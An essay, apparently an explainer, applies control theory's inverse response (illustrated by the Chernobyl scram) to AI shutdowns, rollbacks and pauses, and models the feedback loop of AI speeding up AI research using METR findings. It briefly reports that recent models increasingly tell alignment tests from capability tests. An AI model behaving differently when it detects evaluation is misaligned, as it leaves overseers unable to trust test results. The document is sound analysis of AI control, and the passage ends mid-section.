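# When slowing an AI system down could make it less safe

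## How can a brake make things worse before it makes them better?

An inverse response is a response that first moves opposite to its final direction. When a pilot pulls back on the stick, an ordinary airliner sinks slightly before it climbs, because the control surface at the tail first pushes the tail down. Control engineers call systems that behave this way nonminimum-phase. This matters for AI because many safety proposals are braking interventions, which are meant to lower risk by slowing, stopping or reversing something. Examples include shutting a system down, replacing it with an earlier version (a rollback), and pausing the development of more capable systems. If a braking intervention has an inverse response, danger rises before it falls. If the process being braked is also self-reinforcing, the early rise can do damage before the later fall. Something very similar probably happened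 at Chernobyl.

### The Chernobyl shutdown

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running while it spun down. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. This started a scram, which drives neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor core to stop the chain reaction. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was rising too fast and had passed 530 megawatts, up from about 200. Six seconds after that, an alarm for ruptured fuel channels went off.

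*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group usually cited as INSAG-7, explains how the reactor's control rods could at first speed up the reaction in part of the core. Below its absorbing section, each rod carried a length of graphite called a displacer. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in normal running the displacer kept water out of the space the absorber had left. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Fewer neutrons were absorbed there, so the local chain reaction sped up (engineers say that the rod added reactivity). The absorber followed slowly, because full insertion took 18 seconds.

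This reactor amplified that small local push, which in many reactors would have died away. Boiling water cooled the core, and steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so more power made more steam and more steam made more power. Other effects outweighed this loop in normal operation, but not that night, when the reactor was at low power with nearly all its rods out. A Soviet commission's 1991 report, reprinted by the IAEA, collects calculations in which the power shifted into the bottom two metres of the core and the total rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. The rods jammed around halfway down, before their absorber could fill the core and stop the reaction.

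The recorder for total power, which took its signal from detectors outside the core, showed a small dip and then the rise. Power was falling at the top, where absorber was entering, but climbing at the bottom, so whether the brake worked at first depended on where one measured.

It's not certain that the scram started the runaway. The IAEA group called it "probably a decisive contributory factor", and one Soviet institute calculated that the rods' effect alone would not have damaged the fuel. Nuclear Engineering International describes a rival account, in which slowing pumps and slightly warmer water set off boiling at the bottom of the core. Nobody disputes that the flaw existed. Physicists had found it in 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but never made them, apparently because people believed the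 dangerous conditions would not arise. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the operators did not know about the effect.

Soviet engineers kept the scram and modified it. According to the account the IAEA received, they fitted rods that left no water column at the bottom, cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added 24 fast rods that could act within 2.5 seconds. They also weakened the steam feedback loop by adding fixed absorbers and using richer fuel.

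### Inputs, outputs, poles and zeros

An *input* is something a person can set, such as the position of a rod. An *output* is a quantity someone cares about, such as power at the bottom of the core. A *delay* is the time between a change in the input and its first effect on the output. *Feedback* occurs when an output affects its own causes. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat turns the heating down in a warm room. Positive feedback reinforces a change, as the steam did at Chernobyl.

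When a roughly linear system (one in which twice the push gives twice the effect) is nudged and then left alone, its motion is a sum of terms like $e^{pt}$, where $t$ is time. Each $p$ is a *pole*. If $p$ is negative, the term fades. If $p$ is positive, the term doubles every $\ln 2 / p$, and the pole is called unstable. Stein (2003), a lecture on dangerous control systems that uses Chernobyl as one of its cases, illustrates this with a stick balanced on a hand. The stick's unstable pole is $\sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $L$ is the stick's length. A small tilt doubles every 0.22 seconds for a one-metre stick and every 0.12 seconds for a 30-centimetre stick, which is why short sticks are much harder to balance.

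A *zero* is a growth rate at which several effects of the same input cancel in the output. Engineers call a positive zero a right-half-plane zero, after its place on the chart where they plot such numbers, and write it $z$. Zeros don't affect whether a system is stable, which depends only on its poles.

A system's zeros depend on what one pushes and what one measures, but its poles do not. *The effect of zeros*, a set of university course notes, shows this with two masses joined by springs. Pushing a different mass, or measuring a different motion, changes the zeros and leaves the poles where they were. The notes add that a plane with its control surface at the tail sinks before it climbs, but a plane with the surface at the nose does not. Whether a system has an inverse response therefore depends on which brake is applied and what is measured.

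### Two effects of one brake

Most industrial processes start moving in the direction the controller pushes them, as Control Engineering's *Inverse response is deceptive* points out. InformIT lists distillation columns and boiler steam drums among the exceptions, which have an inverse response and move the opposite way first. Cold water added to a steam drum shrinks the steam bubbles already in it, so the level drops at first. The added water also raises the level, and this effect is larger but slower.

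That is enough to build a model. Suppose someone applies a brake at time zero and holds it, and that:

1. The brake causes a harm that eventually adds $k_1$ to risk and arrives with time constant $T_1$.
2. It also causes a benefit that eventually takes $k_2$ off risk and arrives with time constant $T_2$.

A time constant is the time an effect takes to reach about 63% of its final size. The change in risk is then

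$$r(t) = k_1\left(1 - e^{-t/T_1}\right) - k_2\left(1 - e^{-t/T_2}\right).$$

At the very start, risk changes at the rate $k_1/T_1 - k_2/T_2$. In the end it settles at $k_1 - k_2$. So risk rises first and ends lower exactly when

$$\frac{k_1}{T_1} > \frac{k_2}{T_2} \quad \text{and} \quad k_2 > k_1.$$

In words, the benefit has to be bigger and the harm has to be quicker off the mark.

To find the zero, write the same two effects as engineers do, as functions of a growth rate $s$, and put them over a common denominator:

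$$\frac{k_1}{T_1 s + 1} - \frac{k_2}{T_2 s + 1} = \frac{(k_1T_2 - k_2T_1)\,s - (k_2 - k_1)}{(T_1 s + 1)(T_2 s + 1)}.$$

The top of the fraction vanishes at

$$z = \frac{k_2 - k_1}{k_1T_2 - k_2T_1}.$$

This number is positive because $k_2 > k_1$ makes the numerator positive and the condition on the starting rates makes the denominator positive. The poles, $-1/T_1$ and $-1/T_2$, are both negative, so the model is stable. Vidyasagar (1986), in *On undershoot and nonminimum phase zeros*, proved that a stable linear system starts the wrong way after a sudden, sustained input if and only if it has an odd number of real right-half-plane zeros. This model has one, so its wrong-way start agrees with the theorem.

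This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units of risk. The harm has size 1 and a time constant of half a month, and the benefit has size 3 and a time constant of six months.

| Months after braking | Harm so far | Benefit so far | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 | +0.27 |
| 0.76 (peak) | 0.78 | 0.36 | +0.42 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.46 | +0.40 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
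| 6 | 1.00 | 1.90 | −0.90 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 2.59 | −1.59 |
| Eventually | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Risk peaks at about 0.42 above its starting level after 0.76 months, returns to that level at about 2.4 months, and eventually settles 2 below it. The transfer function has a zero at $2/4.5$, or about 0.44 per month.

When $z$ is smaller, the wrong-way phase lasts longer. If the benefit falls from 3 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, $z$ drops to about 0.10 per month. Risk then peaks at +0.64 and stays above its starting level for about 6.6 months. If the benefit instead stays at 3 but arrives four times faster, with a time constant of 1.5 months, the two starting rates cancel, $z$ goes to infinity, and risk never rises. So a brake that does some permanent harm can still reduce risk from the first day if its benefit comes quickly enough.

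The table gives the change in danger at each moment, and these changes add up over time. If the units are chances of catastrophe per month, and small enough to simply add, the later reduction in danger doesn't offset the extra danger from the first 2.4 months until about 4.5 months after braking. The brake therefore raises transient risk, the danger in the period just after someone applies it, but given a long enough future it lowers total risk, the chance of catastrophe over the whole path. Positive feedback makes it more urgent to know whether the future will be long enough, because a disturbance that doubles every month grows more than fivefold in 2.4 months and may become harder to stop as it grows.

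### Three things that are easy to confuse with it

With a **pure delay**, nothing happens for a while and then risk falls. This is easy to confuse with a wrong-way response, where risk rises before it falls. MathWorks' *What Are Non-Minimum Phase Systems?* explains that both look like a late response. Engineers sometimes even treat the two alike. Control Engineering describes tuning a controller as if the wrong-way phase were dead time, so that it ignores the dip. That is sensible for a boiler when a brief dip in the water level does little harm, but it's a bad idea if the dip can destroy the boiler.

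**A brake that is harmful in the long run.** If $k_1$ is larger than $k_2$, risk ends up higher. But early data may not be enough to tell which kind of brake one has. Suppose the benefit in the example above is replaced by one of size 0.5 with a time constant of one month. After about a week (0.25 months), risk is up 0.28, compared with 0.27 in the original. In the long run, though, the original ends at −2 and this one at +0.5. A rise in risk in the first week is therefore far from enough to conclude either that the brake has failed or that it will eventually reduce risk.

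If instead the benefit is quicker but the harm is larger, $z$ is again positive, but risk falls first and ends higher. Such a brake looks like a success during the early phase. Some critics of a pause fear an early rise in risk, and others fear a false sense of security. The same mathematics describes both concerns, with the signs reversed.

A **rebound on release** is a rise in risk above its original level after the brake is lifted. The two-effect model doesn't produce one if risk has already settled at −2 when the brake comes off. The response runs in reverse, so risk dips to about −2.42, then climbs back to zero and stops there. For risk to overshoot its original level, something outside the model has to build up while the brake is on. In the AI debate, the usual candidate is an overhang, meaning unused capacity, mainly computing power, that allows faster progress after a pause. A brake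 could cause a rebound without an inverse response, or the other way round, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### How much of this carries over to AI?

So far, the inverse response applies to AI only as an analogy. The algebra is proved only for systems that fit its assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured an inverse response in AI development. A brake could do harm quickly and bring benefits slowly. For example, a rollback might bring back a security hole that the newer version had closed, while the safety research it allows time for takes months. But a brake could also help immediately, such as by switching off a system that is doing damage right now. We can't tell from Chernobyl which of these is typical, since it was one reactor with one badly designed set of rods.

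To get beyond analogy, researchers would first need an output to measure. Catastrophic risk can't be measured directly, so they would have to use stand-ins, such as the number of harmful incidents per month, how often a model misbehaves in tests, or how many known flaws remain open. The same brake could move these measures in different directions, as happened with reactivity at the top and bottom of the Chernobyl core.

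The readings would then have to be frequent. Monthly readings of the worked example give +0.40, +0.13 and −0.18, which miss both the steep climb and the peak. If the harm arrived in days, monthly readings could miss it entirely.

The hardest part is probably estimating what the risk would have been without the brake. The model's $r(t)$ is the difference between risk with the brake and risk without it, and AI changes so fast that the risk level before braking is a poor guide to the latter. For a deployed model, a company could roll back the model for some users and not others, then compare the two groups. A pause in the whole field leaves no second group, so any estimate of its $k_1$, $k_2$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ would have to come from modelling or expert judgement.

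Even good estimates of those four numbers would describe only one brake, applied at one strength in one set of conditions. In the equations, a brake twice as strong has exactly twice the effect at every moment. People don't reliably respond in proportion. A competitor might ignore a one-month pause but reorganise its whole strategy around a six-month one. The effect of the rods at Chernobyl also depended on conditions. If the operators had left enough of them partly inserted, with their absorbing tips already well inside the core, pressing the same button would have begun to cut the reaction at once.

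## Why can a harder brake make the first effect worse?

In the two-effect model, doubling the brake's strength doubles both its harm and its benefit, so the early rise in risk stays the same size relative to the final fall. The early rise becomes relatively larger when someone wants the benefit sooner. In the running example, the benefit has a time constant of six months, and getting it faster from the same brake means braking harder than necessary at first and easing off later. The extra braking causes extra harm, which arrives before the benefit.

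The table shows four ways of applying the example's brake. All of them end with risk 2 below its starting level.

| How the brake goes on | Highest rise in risk | Risk back at starting level | Within 5% of final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased in, time constant 3 months | +0.15 | 3.8 months | 24.5 months |
| Full strength at once, then held | +0.42 | 2.4 months | 20.4 months |
| Double strength, easing to full with time constant 3 months | +0.78 | 2.2 months | 11.2 months |
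| Six times full strength, easing to full with time constant 1 month | +1.84 | 1.7 months | 4.9 months |

The hardest brake finishes in under five months instead of twenty, but its peak is more than four times as high as the ordinary brake's. Whether that's a bad trade depends on what the units of danger mean. If the units are small monthly chances of catastrophe that can be added together, the hardest brake adds three times as much extra danger up front (1.9 against 0.64), but makes up for it after about 3.6 months, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary brake. If instead something breaks once danger passes a certain level, the peak is what matters, and the hardest brake is easily the worst of the four.

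### The price of speed

Perhaps a cleverer schedule could get the speed without the peak. It can't, beyond a certain point. Write $y(t)$ for the fall in risk as a fraction of the intended fall, so that $y$ is negative while risk is above its starting level. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, proved that if a system has a right-half-plane zero $z$, any stable feedback loop around it that receives a step command (a sudden request for a lasting change) must satisfy

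$$\int_0^\infty y(t)\,e^{-zt}\,dt = 0.$$

The factor $e^{-zt}$ makes later months count for less. At the example's $z$ of 0.444 per month, the weight halves about every 1.6 months. With this weighting, the time spent on the wrong side of the starting level must exactly balance the time spent on the right side.

This is because the brake's harm and benefit cancel at the growth rate $z$. The integral measures how much of the output there is at that growth rate, where the brake's effect is multiplied by zero however the controller (the person or device that adjusts the brake) uses it. The same is true of the plain brake in the running example, which nobody adjusts, so its harm and benefit have the same weighted total.

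A minimum size for the wrong-way movement follows in two steps. Suppose risk must reach its target by a settling time $t_s$ and stay there. From then on $y$ is about 1, which contributes $e^{-zt_s}/z$ to the integral. Before then, if $u$ is the largest wrong-way movement, the negative part can contribute at most $u(1-e^{-zt_s})/z$. For the two to balance,

$$u \ge \frac{1}{e^{zt_s}-1}.$$

At $z = 0.444$, the wrong-way movement is at least 179% of the intended change if risk must settle within one month, 36% if within three months and 7.5% if within six. Cutting risk by 2 within a month therefore means accepting a rise of at least about 3.6 along the way. *On overshoot and nonminimum phase zeros* (Stewart and Davison, 2006) states that the undershoot "necessarily tends to infinity as the settling time tends to zero".

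This bound is a minimum, and the actual wrong-way peak can be much larger. The hardest brake in the table settles in 4.9 months, for which the minimum is about 12% of the intended change, but its actual peak is 92%. The peak would equal the minimum if risk jumped straight to its worst level, stayed there until the deadline and then jumped to the target, but hardly anything behaves that way. A smaller $z$ also makes the peak larger at any given speed. In an example from Seron and colleagues, the loop's poles stay fixed while $z$ drops from 1 to 0.2 per second, and the wrong-way peak grows from about 1.6 times the intended change to about 9 times.

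### When the danger also feeds on itself

Patience is enough in the cases so far, but not if positive feedback gives the danger an unstable pole $p$. Someone then has to keep measuring and correcting, as when balancing a stick on a hand.

Such a loop suppresses some disturbances and amplifies others. Engineers measure this with the *sensitivity*, $S$, which is the size of a disturbance in the output with the controller acting, divided by its size without the controller. A sensitivity of 0.5 means the disturbance is halved, and a sensitivity of 2 means it is doubled. Sensitivity depends on the disturbance's frequency, or how fast it oscillates. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, because lowering sensitivity at one frequency raises it at another, just as dirt dug from one place piles up elsewhere. An unstable system starts with extra dirt, meaning additional sensitivity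 that the designer has to put somewhere.

With both an unstable pole and a right-half-plane zero, the worst amplification is at least

$$\frac{z+p}{|z-p|}.$$

The course notes *Limitations for SISO systems* (single input, single output) derive such limits from two facts. At the growth rate $z$ the brake has no net effect, so the disturbance passes through unchanged and $S(z)=1$. At the growth rate $p$ the loop has to cancel the runaway completely, so $S(p)=0$. Dividing $S$ by $(s-p)/(s+p)$ leaves the worst amplification unchanged, because that factor has size 1 for every steady oscillation. At $z$ the result has size $(z+p)/|z-p|$. By the maximum modulus principle, a theorem of complex analysis, the loop must amplify some steady oscillation at least that much.

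With $z = 0.444$ per month, the minimum worst-case amplification is about 1.3 if danger doubles every 12 months, 2.3 if it doubles every four months, and 8.1 if it doubles every two months. Control engineers commonly want this figure to be no higher than about 2.

As $p$ approaches $z$, here a doubling time of about 1.56 months, the bound goes to infinity. At exactly that rate, the brake has no net effect on the runaway growth, so no controller can stabilise the system through it. For even faster growth the bound falls again, to 4.6 for monthly doubling, but the problem remains. Seron and colleagues show that when $p$ is larger than $z$, a step command must produce a wrong-way movement of at least $z/(p-z)$ times the intended change, however slowly the controller acts. For monthly doubling, that is almost 1.8 times the intended change.

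A standard example is a pendulum balanced upright on a cart. To move right without dropping the pendulum, the cart must first move left so that the pendulum leans right. In this system $p$ is always slightly larger than $z$. If the pendulum's weight is a tenth of the cart's, the cart must first travel more than 20 times the intended distance in the wrong direction.

The X-29, an American research plane with forward-swept wings, had a milder version of the problem. In one flight condition, its model had an unstable pole at 6 per second and a right-half-plane zero at 26, for which the formula gives a minimum amplification of 1.6. Several design teams tried to meet the usual military stability margin of 45 degrees, and according to Stein, their design tools kept them from seeing that this was impossible. Stein calculated from the limited speed of the plane's structure and computers that the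 best possible margin was about 35 degrees. The plane received an exemption from the specification and completed 374 test flights. So a system can fall short of the usual safety margins and still be usable, but its designers need to know that it does.

### Delay costs more when growth is fast

A disturbance that grows as $e^{pt}$ becomes $e^{pd}$ times larger if nobody can act on it for a time $d$. A stable feedback loop with delay $d$ amplifies some measurement errors by at least the same factor before they reach the controlled quantity. If the system also has an inverse response, the minimum amplification is $e^{pd}$ times the pole-zero factor above.

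Suppose a danger doubles every four months, and evaluators and officials need three months to get from a warning sign to a working brake. The delay alone gives a factor of $2^{3/4}$, or 1.68. With the example's inverse response, the total is $2.28 \times 1.68$, or about 3.8, so a 10% measurement error at the worst frequency becomes an error of at least 38% in what they are controlling. Cutting the delay to one month reduces the total to 2.7. With no delay, it is still 2.3, from the inverse response alone.

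Chernobyl shows why a brake's speed matters relative to the speed of the growth. From the last recorded seconds, Stein estimates the reactor's unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 per second, about the same as that of a balanced ten-foot broomstick. A person can balance a stick that long fairly easily because a hand reacts in a fraction of a second. The control rods needed 18 seconds, which was long enough for about 40 doublings.

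### Gentle or early?

An inverse response is a reason to brake gently, while positive feedback is a reason to brake early and keep correcting quickly. *Limitations for SISO systems* quantifies this conflict with two rules of thumb. To keep the worst amplification to about 2, a loop's bandwidth (roughly, the fastest oscillation it can still control) should be below $z/2$ and above $2p$. The response time is roughly one divided by the bandwidth, so the loop in the running example should take at least 4.5 months to respond. If the danger doubles every 12 months, the loop should take at most 8.7 months, which leaves some room. If the danger doubles every four months, the loop should take at most 2.9 months, and no controller can satisfy both conditions.

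Someone who makes a single decision and sticks to it faces the conflict in another form. Suppose a self-reinforcing problem has size $x$ and grows by $px$ each month, and the running example's brake adds its $r(t)$ to that growth. Someone applies the brake once, at full strength, and leaves it on. An effect in the first month has longer to multiply than an effect in the tenth, so each month's effect counts in proportion to $e^{-pt}$. Adding these up, the largest problem that the brake can stop is

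$$x_{\max} = \frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{k_2}{T_2p+1} - \frac{k_1}{T_1p+1}\right).$$

This comes to 21.7 if the problem doubles every 12 months, 3.2 if it doubles every four months and 0.35 if it doubles every two. It is zero at a doubling time of 1.56 months, where $p$ equals $z$. If the problem grows faster than that, the brake makes it permanently larger. The brake's own effect still turns helpful after 2.4 months, but by then the early harm has grown too large for the later benefit to offset.

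The formula also gives a deadline for applying the brake. A problem of size 1 that doubles every four months reaches 3.2 after about 6.7 months, and after that this brake no longer stops it. With a doubling time of 12 months, the deadline is more than four years away.

As long as $p$ is below $z$, a harder brake can rescue a situation that a gentle one can't, although its first effect is worse. For the problem that doubles every four months, the phased-in brake from the first table can stop a size of at most 2.1, so it has to start within about 4.3 months. The brake that begins at six times full strength can stop a size of 5.5, so it can wait almost ten months. A gentle brake therefore works quite well if it starts early. People who start late have to choose between a brake that is too weak to stop the problem and one that causes a large early rise in danger. If $p$ is above $z$, these results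 reverse, and braking harder only adds to the runaway.

Starting at six times full strength is also possible only if the brake can go that high, and a company that has stopped all its training runs can't slow them any further. Stein emphasises that an unstable system with a limited control input is only *locally* stable, which means that a controller can recover from small disturbances but not large ones. In a simulation of the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move, small commands gave a normal response, but slightly larger ones hit the limit and the plane diverged. The Swedish Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 and again in 1993 because of oscillations in which its control surfaces reached their limits, and its engineers had to redesign the control software twice.

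### Do these limits apply to AI?

There are no measured values of $p$ or $z$ for AI development, so all the months above are illustrations. The proofs also rest on assumptions that AI development may not meet.

The proofs assume one input and one output. An overseer who can also restrict access, add security staff or fund safety research has several inputs, and a second input can sometimes remove the inverse response. The proofs also assume that effects are proportional to causes and that the system's parameters stay constant. These are good approximations for an aircraft making small movements. But if faster AI research shortens the doubling time halfway through a pause, $p$ changes and may cross $z$, so a brake that would have worked at the start may no longer work by the end.

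People are the bigger difficulty, because they react to what they expect. Inverse responses do occur in systems made of people. Maciejowski (2017) lists currency devaluation as an example, alongside climbing aircraft and boiler drums. A devaluation immediately makes imports more expensive, but exporters need time to win new orders, so the trade balance can worsen before it improves. Importers who expect a devaluation may also stock up beforehand, so that the effect starts before the policy does, which cannot happen with a boiler. AI developers who hear that a pause is coming can likewise change their plans in advance, and this changes the system whose zeros and poles are being estimated.

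Advance notice of a change can also loosen the limit on speed, because the controller can start moving before the change is due. In the linear theory, three months' notice at the example's $z$ raises the allowed bandwidth by a factor of about 3.8. With AI, whether notice helps or hurts probably depends on whether the people preparing the brake use it better than the people preparing to get around it.

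Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, is more optimistic about applying control theory to AI. The paper argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, and it identifies ten layers where people can apply control, from physical hardware up to society. Perrier answers the objection that such methods are infeasible for AI systems by arguing that stochastic control, which models noise and uncertainty explicitly, can at least estimate how much control one has. That seems right for the lower layers, where limiting a data centre's power, for example, is ordinary engineering. But the paper's worked example is a linear model with a single output and well-behaved noise, so it demonstrates the method without showing that a real AI system behaves this way. A development pause would act mostly in the upper layers, where Perrier accepts that control theory has to work together with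 the economics of incentives.

The feedback limits also assume that someone measures and corrects continuously. Governments and company boards meet only at intervals, and Seron and colleagues find that the trade-offs are generally more demanding for controllers that act this way. Stein's rule of thumb for aircraft is that the usable bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, with two or three readings per radian (about a sixth of a full oscillation). For a danger that doubles every four months, this would mean roughly one reliable reading a week and the ability to act on it about as quickly.

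The limits on amplification and delay in feedback loops don't apply to a single irreversible decision, such as deleting a model's weights or signing a ban that nobody can lift, because there is no loop. The inverse response still occurs, with the harm coming before the benefit, and the balance between them at growth rate $z$ still holds. The decision-maker also can't correct later for a wrong estimate of $p$ or $z$.

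## Where does AI development feed on itself, and which brakes weaken the loop?

An unstable pole comes from positive feedback, and in AI development the main candidate for such feedback is the use of AI to do AI research. The loop has four steps:

1. A company trains a better model and gives it to its own researchers.
2. The model writes and debugs code, proposes experiments and analyses results, so the researchers can try more ideas each month.
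3. Some of the ideas work. They yield better algorithms and training methods, which get more capability out of the same computing power.
4. The company builds these improvements into its next model, checks it and gives it to the researchers.

The second step already seems to be large. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In *Notes* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this increase makes individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

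Extra labour doesn't speed up progress in proportion, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gap. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic, algorithms must be improving about two to three times faster than before, because training compute also contributes to progress and AI hasn't sped that up. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed-up in labour would be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and calls the figure very uncertain.

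In another loop, better models attract customers and investors, whose money buys computing power for the next models. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but might slow again now that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI. This loop is probably slower than the research loop, since data centres take a long time to build.

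Better models are also better tools for safety work. Uzay Girit and colleagues, also in *Notes*, used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. So progress in AI helps people study models but also makes some of the tests they use less trustworthy. A brake on capability could slow both effects.

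### When does a gain reproduce itself?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a small mathematical model of the research loop. It measures capability by how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale, and has four main quantities:

- **Recursive gain**, $a$, is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more unit of capability, if nothing gets lost along the way.
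- The surviving share, $\chi$, is the fraction of that gain that makes it through the development pipeline. AI-written code that fails its tests, or waits in a queue for human review, doesn't improve the next model.
- **Frontier hardening**, $\sigma$, is the proportional fall in research productivity from one more unit of capability, because the easier improvements have gone.
- The delay, $\tau$, is the time between an improvement in capability and its return as faster research.

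The reproduction number is

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose $a$ is 3, $\chi$ is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, and a laboratory by luck ends up 0.01 units ahead of where it expected to be. Its better models could make research 3% more productive, but only half of that gain takes effect, so research speeds up by 1.5%. The laboratory has also used up some easy improvements, which slows research by 1%. The net speedup is 0.5%, so the lead grows. Here $R$ is 1.5. If only a quarter of the gain took effect, $R$ would be 0.75 and the lead would shrink.

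The same thing in symbols, with $\xi$ for the lead and $v$ for the current speed of progress, is

$$\dot{\xi}(t) = v\left[\,\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau) - \sigma\,\xi(t)\right].$$

More computing power raises $v$, and $v$ multiplies both terms in the bracket because a faster laboratory both gets the benefits and reaches the hard problems sooner. So in the minimal model, extra compute changes how fast a lead grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens. Burtsev notes that in reality compute may also strengthen the gain, raise the surviving share or shorten the cycle. The first two effects would also change $R$.

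The delay also limits how fast a lead can grow. Each round of feedback has to wait for it, so even with extremely fast research a lead can grow by at most a factor of $R$ every $\tau$, a maximum growth rate of $\ln(R)/\tau$. With $R = 1.5$ and a delay of six months, the limit is 0.81 per year, and a lead takes at least 10.3 months to double. With a delay of three months, the limit is 1.62 per year, and the minimum doubling time is 5.1 months.

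This growth rate is an unstable pole. If danger grew at the same rate, the difference between the two delays would matter a lot for the brake in the running example. By the rules of thumb from *Limitations for SISO systems*, an overseer using that brake should take at least 4.5 months to respond. That is feasible if danger doubles every 10.3 months, since the overseer can then take up to 7.4 months, but if it doubles every 5.1 months the maximum falls to 3.7 months and no response time meets both limits.

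In Burtsev's full model, hardening increases without limit as research approaches the best that current methods can do, so $R$ eventually falls below 1, until a breakthrough moves the frontier outwards. Feedback can speed up progress a lot before then. With no feedback, the model takes 24 years to reach an illustrative threshold for artificial general intelligence and another 72 to reach one for superintelligence. With a gain of 15, it takes 4.5 years and then less than six months. Even a gain of 0.5, which never pushes $R$ above 1, brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. Burtsev picked these gains to show a range of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts.

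### Several laboratories

Laboratories learn from each other through papers, shared software, hiring and access to each other's models. Burtsev puts these links into a table, or matrix. Each entry measures how much one laboratory gains from another, divided by the receiving laboratory's hardening. The network's reproduction number is the matrix's spectral radius, roughly the factor by which each round of feedback multiplies a gain once it has spread through the network. Without delays, gains grow when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

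Take three identical laboratories, with invented numbers. Each has a self-gain of 0.7 and receives a cross-gain of 0.25 from each of the others:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.7 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

For identical laboratories, the spectral radius is the sum of a row, here 1.2. Together the laboratories amplify their gains, though none would do so alone. If one stops its research completely, its row and column drop out, and the spectral radius for the other two is $0.7 + 0.25 = 0.95$. This is below 1, so the amplification ends.

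With a cross-gain of 0.35 instead, the network's gain starts at 1.4, and pausing one laboratory lowers it only to 1.05, which is still above 1. Pausing a second laboratory would lower it to 0.7. A modest cut in sharing between the two remaining laboratories would also be enough, because their combined gain falls below 1 once the cross-gain is below 0.3.

If the laboratory only slows down, the threshold doesn't move. Halving its speed halves both what it gains from feedback and what it loses to hardening, so the network stays at 1.2, although gains grow more slowly. If any one laboratory has a self-gain above 1, pausing all the others can't bring the network below 1. All this assumes that the remaining laboratories carry on as before, though rivals might well react to a pause.

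Burtsev's own scenarios also separate effort from sharing. In one, three weakly connected laboratories work at normal effort, and the gap between the first general intelligence and the first superintelligence is 6.1 years. In another, open laboratories work at 80% of that effort but share much more, and the gap is 2.8 years. The longer gap doesn't make secrecy safe, because sharing also spreads safety methods and lets outsiders check results, and the model includes neither effect.

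### What METR measured at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published two analyses that bear on how strong the loop is. For one of them, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks with the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

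The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

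METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it could accelerate other developers. That worry is reasonable if knowledge transfers easily between laboratories, but it means that some of the data outsiders need to estimate the loop's strength could also strengthen the loop. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its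 compute between capabilities and safety, so outsiders can't tell from METR's work whether safety work is keeping up with capabilities work.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and nobody attributed that to AI systems doing research. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024, so its jump in late 2025 might be a delayed version of the same one. METR's unpublished evidence may rule this out, but the public benchmark trend doesn't.

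### What the loss data add

METR's other analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), used figures that OpenAI had just released. Companies train a model to predict text before they train it to reason or hold a conversation, and the *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts. The analysis covers 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

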